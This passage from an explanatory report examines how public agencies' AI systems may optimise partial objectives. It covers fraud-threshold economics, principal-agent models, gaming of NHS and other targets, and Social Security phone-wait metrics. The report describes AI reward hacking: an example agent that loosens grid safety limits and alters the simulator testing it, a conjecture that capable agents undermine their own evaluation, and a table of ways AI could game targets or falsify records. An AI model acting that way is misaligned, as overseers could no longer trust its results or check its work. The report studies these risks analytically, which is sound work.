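| Observability (Wilson) | Whatever the agency already records | The objective changes when a new outcome measure becomes available | An agency with good outcome data still chooses a count of activity |
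| Blame avoidance | Fewer errors of the kind that make the news | The threshold moves after a scandal, while fraud rates and costs stay the same | The threshold stays put through scandals on both sides |
| Legislative control | The aims of the coalition that passed the law | The objective follows the legal burden of proof and outlasts ministers, and organised groups suffer fewer false positives | The objective changes while the law does not |
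| Ministers set the goals | The current minister's public promise | The objective changes soon after a new minister or savings pledge, with the same staff and law | The objective survives a change of government |
| Public service motivation | The measure closest to the mission as staff see it | Staff adopt a measure that makes their own figures worse, or resign over a narrow target | Staff drop the better measure once it hurts their figures |

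## What goes wrong when a system optimises a partial measure

Whichever theory fits an agency, its AI system will probably have an objective that covers only part of what the public wants. This can do little harm or a great deal. Economists and computer scientists have built formal models that help distinguish these cases, and the simplest concerns one decision about one claim.

### The fraud threshold in numbers

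Suppose the invented housing agency's tool estimates the probability p that a claim is fraudulent. Suspending the payment and checking the claim costs the agency $100. If the claim is fraudulent, the agency saves $3,000. If it is honest, the claimant loses $800 through late fees, emergency borrowing and similar expenses while waiting for the rent money.

An agency that counts only its own budget expects to gain 3,000p − 100, so it acts when p is above 100/3,000, or 3.3%. If the claimant's loss counts too, the expected gain is 3,000p − 100 − 800(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 900/3,800, or 23.7%. Both calculations weigh expected costs as the blame threshold does, following the general rule in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

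Checking a claim between the two thresholds benefits the agency but, on average, leaves the public worse off. If the agency checks 100 claims that each have a 10% chance of being fraudulent, it spends $10,000 and saves $30,000, so it reports a gain of $20,000. The 90 honest claimants lose $72,000 between them, so the public is $52,000 worse off overall.

Now suppose the agency can keep a $1,500 penalty from each fraudster. It gains $4,500 from every fraud it catches, and its threshold falls to 2.2%. It's debatable whether the penalty should also affect the public's threshold, which falls to 17.0% if the penalty counts as a gain to the public and stays at 23.7% if it is only a transfer of money.

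Some honest people will pay what the agency demands because they have lost their documents or can't face an appeal. If 1% of wrongly accused claimants pay the full $4,500, the agency collects an average of $45 from each honest person it accuses, and its threshold falls to 1.2%. If 2.3% pay, the average is about $103, more than the cost of the check. The agency then makes money by accusing anybody, including people it knows to be innocent. The public's threshold doesn't change, because these people lose whatever the agency gains from them.

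The claimant's $800 loss depends heavily on what happens after a flag. If the agency keeps paying while it checks, the loss nearly disappears and the public's threshold falls to about 3.3% as well, although the agency will pay real fraudsters for a few more weeks. If a suspension leads to an eviction that costs the family $5,000, the public's threshold rises to 64%.

Commercial fraud detection normally leaves out customers' losses. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) assumes that half of wrongly blocked card purchases never go through on the card, and counts only the lost fee of 1.75%. Blocking an honest €100 purchase is therefore counted as a loss of about €0.88. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) measures savings as the fraud caught minus administrative costs. Banks still have some reason to care about false positives,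 because an annoyed customer can move to another bank, whereas a housing claimant has only one agency to apply to.

The threshold formula also works only if the model's scores are accurate probabilities. The textbook chapter *Cost-Sensitive Learning* explains that many models rank cases correctly but produce scores that don't match the true rates. The housing tool has a further problem because its label counts all recorded overpayments as fraud. If only half of them are fraud, a claim that scores 24% has a 12% chance of being fraudulent. An agency that used the public's costs with this label would still suspend far too many people unless it raised the threshold to about 47%.

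These sums leave out deterrence. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm whose audits discourage cheating but also flag some honest applicants. As audits increase, total welfare rises and then falls, and the firm prefers more audits than would maximise it. A firm can also save money by auditing less and punishing more. A 10% chance of losing $5,000 and a 1% chance of losing $50,000 are both an expected loss of $500, but the second needs far fewer audits and would ruin the occasional innocent person. The firm will want very few audits and enormous penalties unless something caps the penalty or makes the firm count harm to the wrongly accused.

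### Strong rewards for one of several tasks

So far the agency has chosen only a threshold, but people who work towards a measure also choose how to spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer could measure some of the work. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, a practice that might lead teachers to spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

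In their model, an agent divides time between two tasks. The employer values both but can measure only one, and pays a salary plus a bonus for measured performance. The agent is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. With any bonus, the agent earns more by working on the measured task, and so spends all their time on it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay no bonus, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

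Suppose a caseworker is happy to work 40 hours a week, and the value of a week's work is the number of hours spent closing claims multiplied by the number spent checking that the decisions are right. On a fixed salary, the caseworker follows instructions and spends 20 hours on each, for a value of 400. With a bonus for closed claims, the caseworker might work 50 hours but spend them all closing claims, so the value would be zero.

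This is an extreme case, since few bonuses make people abandon a task completely. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus, leaving risk aside, is

B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one, and k is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour of closing claims is worth $10, an hour of checking is worth $15 and k is 0.4, the best bonus is $4. If k is 0.8, it is −$2, so the employer should discourage people from closing claims. But k can also be negative, when doing more of one task makes the other easier. At −0.4 the best bonus is $16, which is more than the measured work is worth by itself. If the measure is noisy and the agent dislikes risk, the best bonus is closer to zero in all of these cases.

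So the model predicts that targets do damage where tasks compete for the same time and nobody can see the neglected one, not in general. Those conditions may hold in some hospitals and ambulance services with waiting-time targets. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another. The housing agency could pay one team for closing claims and have a separate team on fixed salaries check them.

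Software doesn't get tired or want a bonus, but it has limited computing power to divide between the qualities people want from its work. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt the multitask model to AI on this basis. For each quality, they calculate a distortion index, which is the weight the system effectively gives it divided by the weight its designer would give it. The index is

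λ × (r/w) + (1 − λ)

where r is the quality's weight in the evaluation, w is its true weight, and λ is how far the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives the system's behaviour. For a quality that nobody evaluates, r is zero. Suppose an AI agent drafts decision letters, speed and fairness matter equally (w = 1 for both), and the evaluation covers only speed, with r = 2. If λ is 0.6, the index is 1.6 for speed and 0.4 for fairness. If each quality improves with the square root of the resources spent on it, the agent spends 94% of its resources on speed instead of the ideal 50%, and the total value of its work falls by about 14%.

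Wang and Huang prove that some distortion always remains if the evaluation misses any quality and has any influence on the system. The distortion can still be small, and they note that it shrinks when unmeasured qualities improve along with measured ones. They also argue that it worsens as agents get more tools, because the ways tools can interact multiply faster than anyone can test them. If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 qualities to check, and 20 create at least 210. But these counts treat every quality as equally important. An agency could do well by evaluating the few that matter most, even if it missed nearly all the others.

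### Whether the measure moves with the goal

A bonus can misdirect effort even within a single task. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied pay based on a measure other than the employer's real objective. He found that such pay generally fails to produce the best result, and that the size of the loss depends on whether the kinds of extra effort that raise the measure most are also those that do the most good.

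Suppose half of an investigator's cases are clerical errors and half are organised fraud, and the investigator can tell which is which. Each unit of effort on a clerical error adds $8 to recorded overpayments but brings $2 of public benefit. Each unit on organised fraud adds $2 to recorded overpayments and brings $8 of public benefit. Each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last, so e units cost the investigator e²/2 dollars.

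If the agency pays a dollar for each recorded dollar, the investigator puts 8 units into every clerical error and 2 into every fraud case. The average case brings $16 of benefit at a cost of $17, so the scheme is worse than having no bonus. The agency's best rate under this measure is about 47 cents per recorded dollar, which yields a net gain of $3.76 per case. If the agency could pay for the real benefit instead, the net gain would be $17 per case.

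A manager who compared regional offices might never notice the problem. Large offices record more overpayments and also stop more fraud, so the two figures rise together across offices even though every investigator is working on the wrong cases. Collecting more data wouldn't help much, because averaging over more cases reduces only the noise in a measure. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, calls this noise risk and separates it from distortion, which is the mismatch in this example.

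*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) contains a similar result for AI systems that learn by imitating their own successful attempts. When a proxy defines success, the improvement at each decision depends on how well the proxy's ranking of actions correlates with their true worth and how strongly the proxy separates one action from another. A proxy with a correlation of 0.5 can do as well as the true criterion if it separates actions twice as strongly. If the correlation is negative, training on the proxy makes the decision worse.

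### Goals that leave something out

Recorded overpayments are a distorted measure of public benefit. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider goals that correctly represent some of the things people value but omit others. These things compete for limited resources, so beyond some point, increasing one means reducing another. If a system that maximises such a goal reaches a stable state, everything the goal omits is at its lowest possible level. If anything omitted were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to improve something in the goal.

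Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. None of the four amounts can fall below zero, and their squares can add up to no more than 100. The designers put only revenue and quality into the goal because these are easier to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and the system shifts resources evenly from the omitted pair to the measured pair.

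| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | What the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Back to the starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Anyone who evaluated the system at the best point would have been right to call it a success. Between the last two rows, the system improves its own measure by 1% and reduces total value by about 12%.

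In the example, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit. One is that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, which tends to hold when each extra unit of a good thing is worth less than the one before. Another is that at least one thing the objective omits can fall far enough. Legal rights can prevent unlimited loss by setting a floor. If a rule lets every claimant keep part of the rent money until a hearing, and somebody enforces it, the system cannot take that part away, whatever its objective.

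A later paper, *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), examines how bad the worst proxy could be when the possible outcomes have limits. A proxy can lead to a disaster only if the disaster is an efficient outcome, meaning that no other possible outcome is better in every respect. The worst efficient outcome in the recommendation example puts everything into one of the four, for a total of 10. This doesn't show that anyone would choose such a proxy, but an agency could use the same reasoning before it buys a system and consider the most extreme efficient outcome the system could reach.

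### The objective as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract to explain why designers leave things out. People who write contracts fail to foresee some situations, find others too expensive to cover, and leave out anything a court couldn't verify. Sometimes they leave a gap deliberately because they expect to know more later. Designers of objectives leave gaps for much the same reasons, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard them as routine and predictable. At the housing agency, nobody foresaw that claimants in hospital would miss its letters, and appeal results arrived too late to serve as a target.

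Incomplete contracts usually work because the law and ordinary social norms supply the missing terms. Someone paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Similarly, a caseworker told to recover overpayments would usually know better than to suspend payments to someone whose file shows that they are in intensive care, but a scoring model is trained only to predict its label.

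Language models weaken this contrast, because they have learned many ordinary norms from text and would probably point out the hospital stay. But *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) argues that nobody can specify the right response to every possible input. The vendor's training therefore still determines what the model does where its instructions don't apply, as it did with the DOGE prompt. People also ignore implied terms when their jobs depend on it, as the hypothetical caseworker did with unanswered letters. They still have an advantage, because some caseworkers in a large office will refuse or complain.

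If gaps are unavoidable, agencies need to be able to revise objectives easily. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) compares models that have a fixed weighting of goals built in with a design that keeps the weighting separate. Building the weights in helps when the goal is stable and correct, but makes the model harder to adapt when the goal may change. The housing agency could have one model predict fraud and another predict the harm of a suspension, then combine the predictions using published weights. If a court ruled that the agency had undervalued claimants' losses, it could change the weights the same day instead of commissioning a new model.

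### What a stronger optimiser changes

Automation makes acting on a flag cheaper. If a computer can suspend a payment and check the claim for $1 instead of $100, the housing agency's threshold falls from 3.3% to 0.03%, but the public's falls only from 23.7% to 21.1%, because most of the public's cost was the harm to claimants. Automation also removes the limit that investigators' hours placed on how many people a bad threshold could hurt, and it repeats the same mistake on every similar claim.

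More accurate prediction can remove much of the conflict between an agency and the public, even if the agency's objective stays the same. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are fraudulent and that a crude tool gives every claim a fraud score of 5%. The agency suspends all of them and gains $50,000, while honest claimants lose $760,000. A perfect tool would flag only the 50 fraudulent claims, so the agency would gain $145,000 and honest claimants would lose nothing. Greater accuracy can't remove the conflict if enough innocent people pay without contesting the accusation, because the agency then profits from accusing people it knows are honest.

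A stronger system can also search more options, and whether this helps depends on the errors in the measure. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) considers a measure equal to the true goal plus independent noise, and an optimiser that picks the highest-scoring of N candidates. The gain in the measure grows roughly with √(2 ln N), so going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises it by about 41%. The real share of that gain equals the square of the correlation between the measure and the goal, however large N is. Searching more candidates therefore increases both the real gain and the gap between the measured and real gains, in the same proportion.

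This reassuring result fails when a measure is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how, as such errors become more common, stronger optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. Benefit records may well contain such errors. If a clerk types a yearly income into a box for monthly income, the claim will go to the top of the list of suspected frauds.

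*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that can do much more than rank files. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractical amount of information about what they want. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, so the danger comes from the agent's competence. In one example, a coding agent that runs an electricity grid is rewarded for reducing outages. It loosens the safety limits that trigger shutdowns, then alters the simulator that tests its code.

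The proof assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about outcomes of other kinds. That seems too pessimistic for language models, which generalise from what they have learned about human norms. The result matters little for a fraud model that only ranks cases, but more for agents that can stop payments, write to claimants and edit records. Wang and Huang similarly conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, agents will start to undermine their own evaluation, though they say they haven't fully proved this.

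Using a more capable system doesn't change whose losses are counted. A vendor that earns a share of savings, as under a payment formula in US Medicare, has the same reason to ignore patients' losses whether it uses a spreadsheet or the best available model.

### When a partial measure is good enough

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a partial goal does no harm if the system can't affect anything the goal omits. A tool that only reorders a queue of claims may come close to this if every claimant still gets an answer on time. A partial goal helps if it covers what people currently care about most, the system wastes nothing, and someone revises the goal or stops the system soon enough. The recommendation system meets these conditions until all four amounts are equal. If a system might destroy a lot of what people value for a tiny gain in its goal, the safest choice in the model is never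 to switch it on.

Limiting how hard a system optimises can work too. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that a goal containing very little information about what people want can still improve on no optimisation at all, provided the system doesn't pursue it too far. The theorem shows only that a suitable goal and limit exist, not how to find them, so an agency would have to look for the point at which real outcomes stop improving.

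To find that point, the agency needs some measurement of real outcomes that its target doesn't influence, such as a random audit. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that proxies don't always become harmful, and recommends validating each one under the pressures it will face and for the choices it will guide. A six-month pilot in which nobody's budget or contract depends on recorded overpayments could show that they track fraud well, but the agency would learn very little about what will happen once the vendor's renewal depends on them.

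## How public services have gamed performance targets

Governments have tied budgets and careers to numerical targets for decades, and researchers have studied how the people who run public services respond.

### Ambulances, hospitals and three forms of gaming

In 2001 Tony Blair's government began publishing star ratings for the trusts that run hospitals, ambulances and other parts of the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Each trust received one overall score based on about 50 targets, a few of which mattered most. A poor score brought public shaming and put managers' jobs at risk. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, used official statistics, audits, inspections and surveys to examine how this system of "targets and terror" had worked. They looked for three forms of gaming that economists had documented in Soviet factories.

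Ratchet effects arise when next year's target depends on this year's results. A manager who does very well will face a harder target, and so has a reason to hold back. The economist Alec Nove wrote in 1958 that a wise Soviet director fulfils 105% of the plan but never 125%. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found the same effect in NHS cost targets in the 1990s.

Threshold effects arise when performance is judged only by whether it meets a set level. Weak performers try harder, strong ones can slip without penalty, and results cluster around the threshold. English ambulance trusts had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before star ratings were introduced, some managed only 40%. Once the target counted towards the ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%, but trusts tended to aim for 75% and go no further. There were strong allegations that some had moved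 depots from the countryside into towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes. Such moves would have made rural patients wait longer without causing the trust to miss its target.

Output distortion means improving what is measured at the expense of what is not. One major hospital had a target for how long new eye patients waited for an appointment, and met it by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. The hospital's incident forms showed that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result, and that is probably an underestimate.

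Some ambulance trusts altered their recorded response times instead of improving the service. Without tampering, the number of responses declines unevenly from one minute to the next. In a third of trusts, inspectors found evidence that staff had "corrected" the times, which produced a spike at the eight-minute target and a shortage just after it. Trusts also had a lot of freedom over which calls the target covered. Some classed fewer than 10% of their emergency calls as life-threatening, and others more than 50%.

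Hospital emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waiting times. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they could be sure of seeing them in time, which left fewer ambulances for other emergencies. A separate target required hospitals to give patients a bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.

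Official figures show that the share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by spring 2004. In patient surveys, 69% said they had been seen within four hours in 2002/03 and 77% in 2004/05, when the official figure was 96%. People are not very good at judging how long they have waited, but there is no obvious reason why their accuracy would have changed in two years. Their answers suggest a real improvement of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 18 in the official figures.

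Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was, because nobody had audited the data systematically. Where someone had checked, the share of organisations involved ranged from 7% (3 of 41 trusts had deliberately misreported waiting lists) to 33% (the share of ambulance trusts with altered response times). They suspected that central government preferred not to investigate closely, since the figures made it look successful too.

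### Altered tests and well-timed reports

Chicago's schools had a similar problem with falsified records. From 1996, pupils with low scores on the school district's multiple-choice tests could have to repeat a year, and schools with low scores could go on probation. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), searched several years of answer sheets for signs that teachers or administrators had altered them. When a teacher cheats, the class's scores tend to jump in one year and fall back the next, when the pupils have a different teacher. A teacher who is short of time will also fill in the same run of answers on many sheets, so pupils who missed easy questions may share an identical string of correct answers to hard ones.

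Jacob and Levitt combined these two signs and estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year. Cheating responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives. In 2002 the district let them test their method by giving more than 100 classes a second, closely supervised exam. Scores in the suspected classes fell sharply, while classes that had improved without suspicious answers kept their gains. The algorithm served the public well because it used a good proxy for cheating and the district checked its results before acting on them.

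American job-training centres improved their performance figures without falsifying them. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, a federal programme for poor and unemployed people, a centre could earn extra money if enough of its trainees had jobs on the day they formally left the programme. The centre had some control over that date because it could keep a trainee enrolled for up to about 90 days after the training ended. Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke found in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) that centres timed these departures to increase their awards, promptly reporting trainees who had jobs and keeping the others enrolled in case they found work.

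Suppose 60 of a centre's 100 trainees have jobs on any given day, but 80 have a job at some point during the 90 days. If the centre reports everyone on a fixed day, its employment rate is 60%. If it reports each trainee on a day when they have a job, if there is one, the rate is 80%, although the trainees have done the same amount of work. Courty and Marschke also found evidence that choosing dates this way made the training less effective.

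### Changing what counts

Officials who are far from front-line work can also game a measure through how they define it. Hood and Piotrowska studied how British government departments classified their spending between the early 1990s and the mid-2010s, using official documents and more than 100 interviews. They call the main technique creative categorisation, in which officials change how spending is labelled, though the money may be spent exactly as before. If ministers have promised to protect health spending, for example, officials have a reason to label as much spending as possible as health. They also have a reason to relabel administration costs that ministers have promised to cut.

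Hood and Piotrowska count a practice as gaming only if it is neither clearly illegal nor clearly for personal gain, so it is closer to tax avoidance than to tax evasion. Their case studies cover protected budgets, changes in accounting rules and public-private partnerships, some of which kept the cost of new buildings out of the official public spending figures. They conclude that the sums were large enough to matter and that gaming made governments harder to hold to account. Each new category a finance ministry creates to control spending also gives officials a new boundary to exploit.

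This gaming is hard to detect from totals. Economists often look for a persistent gap between a government's yearly deficits and the growth of its debt, on the theory that a large gap means hidden spending. Over fifteen years, Britain's gap averaged close to zero. It rose sharply around 2008, but only because the government was openly buying shares in failing banks.

In 2020 the UK government met a coronavirus testing target by counting test kits before anyone had used them. On 2 April, when the country was carrying out roughly 10,000 tests a day, the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 a day by the end of the month. On 30 April the government reported about 122,000, including some 40,000 kits that it had counted when it posted them to people's homes or sent them to other sites. Within a few days the daily total had dropped below 100,000 again. David Norgrove, the chair of the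 UK Statistics Authority, wrote that the government seemed to want the largest possible number of tests, "even at the expense of understanding".

The government missed its testing target by nearly a fifth and used a generous count to hide the shortfall. But it carried out about eight times as many tests as it had four weeks earlier. The target probably contributed to this increase, although the country would have expanded testing in a pandemic anyway.

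### Targets that did more good than harm

Evidence of gaming does not show that a service would have been better without the target. Researchers need a comparison to test that, and the United Kingdom had an unplanned one. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran health services similar to England's but did not publish star ratings or threaten managers' jobs in the same way. According to Bevan and Hood, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for planned hospital treatment at the end of March 2003, compared with 10% of those waiting in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

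Carol Propper and colleagues, in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), compared how waiting times changed in England and in Scotland before and after England introduced its targets. This comparison removes the effects of anything that influenced both countries equally, such as medical advances. They found that the targets reduced waiting times. They also looked for the damage that the multitask model predicts, but found no sign that English hospitals had moved effort away from less closely monitored work or that patients left hospital in worse health. They suggest that targets may work where people broadly agree that performance has to improve, as they did about NHS waiting lists.

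Steven Kelman and John Friedman studied the four-hour target for emergency waiting times in English hospitals in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction* (2009). They listed the ways hospitals might have neglected other work or made their performance look better than it was, and tested each against hospital data. Waiting times had improved dramatically, and the researchers found no evidence of any of the harmful effects.

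*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2018), by Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye, uses individual patient records to examine England's four-hour target for emergency departments. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from minute to minute. In England it jumped just before four hours and fell just afterwards, a pattern that usually makes people suspect gaming. Gruber and his colleagues estimated what the smooth curve would have looked like, and from it how long the affected patients would otherwise have waited. They then compared these patients' treatment and survival with what the pattern among unaffected patients would predict.

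The four-hour target for emergency departments shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their mortality by about 14%. It also distorted medical decisions by leading doctors to admit more patients to hospital wards, which stopped the clock but cost money. Gruber and his colleagues thought the shorter waits, rather than the extra admissions, had probably reduced mortality. A spike in the number of recorded times at a target's threshold is therefore ambiguous. Somebody had altered the times at the ambulance trusts, but much of the spike in emergency departments came from doctors treating people sooner.

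These results are compatible with Bevan and Hood's. National averages can miss serious harm to a small group, and the 25 people who lost their sight would not have affected mortality figures. A collection of scandals, however, leaves out the patients who benefited, because inspectors don't write reports about people who were treated an hour earlier and survived. The studies that measured overall effects are better evidence on whether to have a target, while the scandals are more useful for deciding what else to measure once it exists.

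### Why some targets held up better

One difference between these targets is how closely they measure what people want. Patients dislike waiting, and in an emergency it can kill them, so a hospital that actually shortens its waiting times helps them even if its managers care only about their rating. Having a job on one particular day is a much weaker proxy for a better working life. Test scores are somewhere in between, since pupils who have learned more get higher scores, at least when nobody alters the answers.

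A target's effect also depends on whether the measured and unmeasured work compete, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. The eye clinic had a fixed number of appointments, so each extra one for a new patient left one fewer for follow-ups. In an emergency department, by contrast, moving patients through faster frees space and staff for other patients.

People also compare how hard it is to improve with how hard it is to fake improvement. A teacher can't make up a year of lost learning in the week before a test, but can alter thirty answer sheets in an evening. The coronavirus testing target was easier to meet honestly, because laboratories could expand quickly with enough money. Even then, officials changed how they counted tests to cover the last part of the gap, where real tests were hardest to add in time.

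The last difference is who controls the records. Ambulance trusts decided when the clock started and which calls were life-threatening, and training centres chose the reporting date. Hospital staff cannot easily alter a patient's date of death, so mortality was a useful check on the four-hour target. Mortality can still mislead if it becomes the target. Bevan and Hood mention anecdotal evidence that surgeons grew reluctant to operate on high-risk patients once their death rates were public, although these patients stand to gain the most from surgery.

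Performance targets normally operate under a mix of good and bad conditions. The four-hour target for emergency departments measured something valuable, but hospitals recorded their own times, so it led to both faster treatment and queues of ambulances.

### What carries over to AI systems

Public services did much of this gaming without lying. An AI system that optimises the same measure could game it in the same way, even if no human intended it and the system had no concept of cheating.

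| Form of gaming | Example with human staff | Could an AI system do it with nobody cheating? |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold effects | Ambulance trusts aim for the target and no further | Yes, whenever its objective counts only cases on the right side of a line |
| Output distortion | A clinic delays follow-up appointments | Yes, if it controls work that its objective omits |
| Choosing easier cases | Surgeons avoid high-risk patients | Yes, if it selects cases and its objective is a success rate |
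| Timing | Training centres pick the best reporting date | Yes, if it controls the date |
| Creative categorisation | Officials count posted kits as tests | Yes, if it assigns the categories; otherwise a person has to define them that way |
| Ratchet effects | Factory directors hold back output | Not a model that only scores cases, but its managers and vendor might |
| Falsifying records | Teachers alter answer sheets | Only if it can edit the records that determine its score |

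Suppose ambulance dispatch software is designed to maximise the share of calls reached within eight minutes. One ambulance is free, two minutes away from two patients who need it. The first has been waiting nine minutes and the second five. Sending the ambulance to the first patient adds nothing to the objective, because that call has already missed the target. The software will send it to the second patient, and will keep passing over the first as long as there is another call it can reach in time. A human dispatcher under pressure might do this occasionally, but most would find it hard to leave someone waiting for that reason.

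Human reluctance to game targets probably limited gaming in the NHS. Bevan and Hood describe some providers as "saints" who report their own failures. St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations itself. If every hospital in England used the same booking software with the same bad objective, they would all follow that objective unless staff overruled the software.

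Ratchet effects, in which people hold back this year to avoid a harder target next year, arise only if someone cares about next year's target. A fraud-detection model does not plan for future targets, but a vendor whose renewal terms depend on this year's savings may hold back some improvements for later. An AI agent that plans ahead and has information about how its principal sets targets could in theory do the same.

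An AI system that cannot falsify records can still be affected by people who do. If an agency trains a model to decide where to station ambulances, and the training data include the altered response times, the model will treat towns with long delays as already meeting the standard and send them no extra ambulances. Agents that can write to an agency's records pose a more direct risk because they could falsify the records themselves, much as the agent in Marklund and colleagues' example altered the simulator used to test it.

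### Telephone waits at the US Social Security Administration

AI can also improve a measure without having been built to optimise it. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, received about 94 million calls on its national telephone line in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025. The agency aimed to cut its "average speed of answer" to 12 minutes by the end of that year. *Improve the National 800 Number Service*, the government's web page on the goal, defines this as the time between a call entering the queue and an agent answering, excluding time in self-service. It also describes the target as a budgeted workload measure, so the figure presumably matters when the agency asks for money.

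Since August 2024 the Social Security Administration (SSA) has used a new telephone platform with an AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled about 300,000 calls a month in fiscal year 2024 and almost 2.9 million a month in fiscal year 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren doubted the agency's published waiting times and asked the SSA Office of the Inspector General to check them, which led to its report *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

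The Inspector General's office found that the published figures were accurate and that service had improved. The average speed of answer was about 13 minutes in October 2024, rose to 30 in January 2025 and fell to 7 in September. However, the agency records a wait of zero minutes for callers who accept its first offer of a callback. A literal reading of the definition on the government's web page would include their wait for the callback, because they keep their place in the queue.

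Counting callbacks as zero wait greatly lowers the Social Security Administration's average. Over the year, 23.8 million callers received a callback and 9.3 million stayed on the line until an employee answered. Those who stayed waited 59 minutes on average, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). Including the callbacks as zeros lowers that average to less than 17 minutes, close to the yearly average of 15 that the Inspector General's office reported. The people who chose callbacks waited 109 minutes on average. Counting both kinds of wait in full would give an average of about 95 minutes. That would overstate the burden, since someone expecting a callback can do other things in the meantime, but counting the wait as zero understates it.

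In September 2025 the Social Security Administration comfortably met its 12-minute target, although people on hold that month waited about 19 minutes on average and people expecting a callback waited about 62. The agency nevertheless described the figure that met the target as its "average wait time" (Social Security Administration, 2025). The measure also excludes waits on the roughly 25 million calls that ended without any service during the year. These include callbacks that employees never made, which the agency cancels at the end of each day.

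The average speed of answer is calculated only from calls that agents answer, so it falls when the chatbot removes a caller from the queue and everyone behind them gets through sooner. It falls by the same amount whether the chatbot solved the caller's problem, which is a real improvement, or frustrated them into hanging up.

The agency has little data on how often each happens. From May to September 2025, 3.8 million callers hung up on the automated system before giving a response or completing a task. A caller who gave up after hearing an irrelevant answer would probably count as served. In the agency's survey, 87% of respondents said their first contact had resolved their issue, but the survey covers only people who spoke to an employee. The agency collects feedback on automation through a form on its website. KFF Health News describes one caller, John McGing, who asked how to prevent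 overpayments to his son and received stock answers to generic questions whatever he said.

The yearly total of 34.7 million automated calls may be too high. Until April 2025 the system counted every automated response as a separate call, so a caller who asked about two things counted twice, and the total includes months before then.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from automation. Between June and July 2025 the average fell from 13.3 minutes to 7.5, just as the agency moved about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the telephones. The president of a union that represents local office staff told Government Executive (2025) that any gains came from added staff, not technology. Added staff can't explain all of the improvement, because the average had already fallen from 30 minutes in January to 12 in May while the number of telephone staff shrank by 9%.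 Demand also dropped over those months, after a surge that the agency attributed to a new law on benefits for public employees. The Inspector General's office credited both the platform and the staff changes.

Moving the staff could have caused output distortion, since they did no local office work on the days they answered telephones. The Inspector General's office did not audit whether it did, but the agency's own figures show no such harm. In *SSA Testimony FY 2027 Budget* (2026), Social Security Administration commissioner Frank Bisignano reported that average waits at local offices had fallen from 30 minutes to 21.

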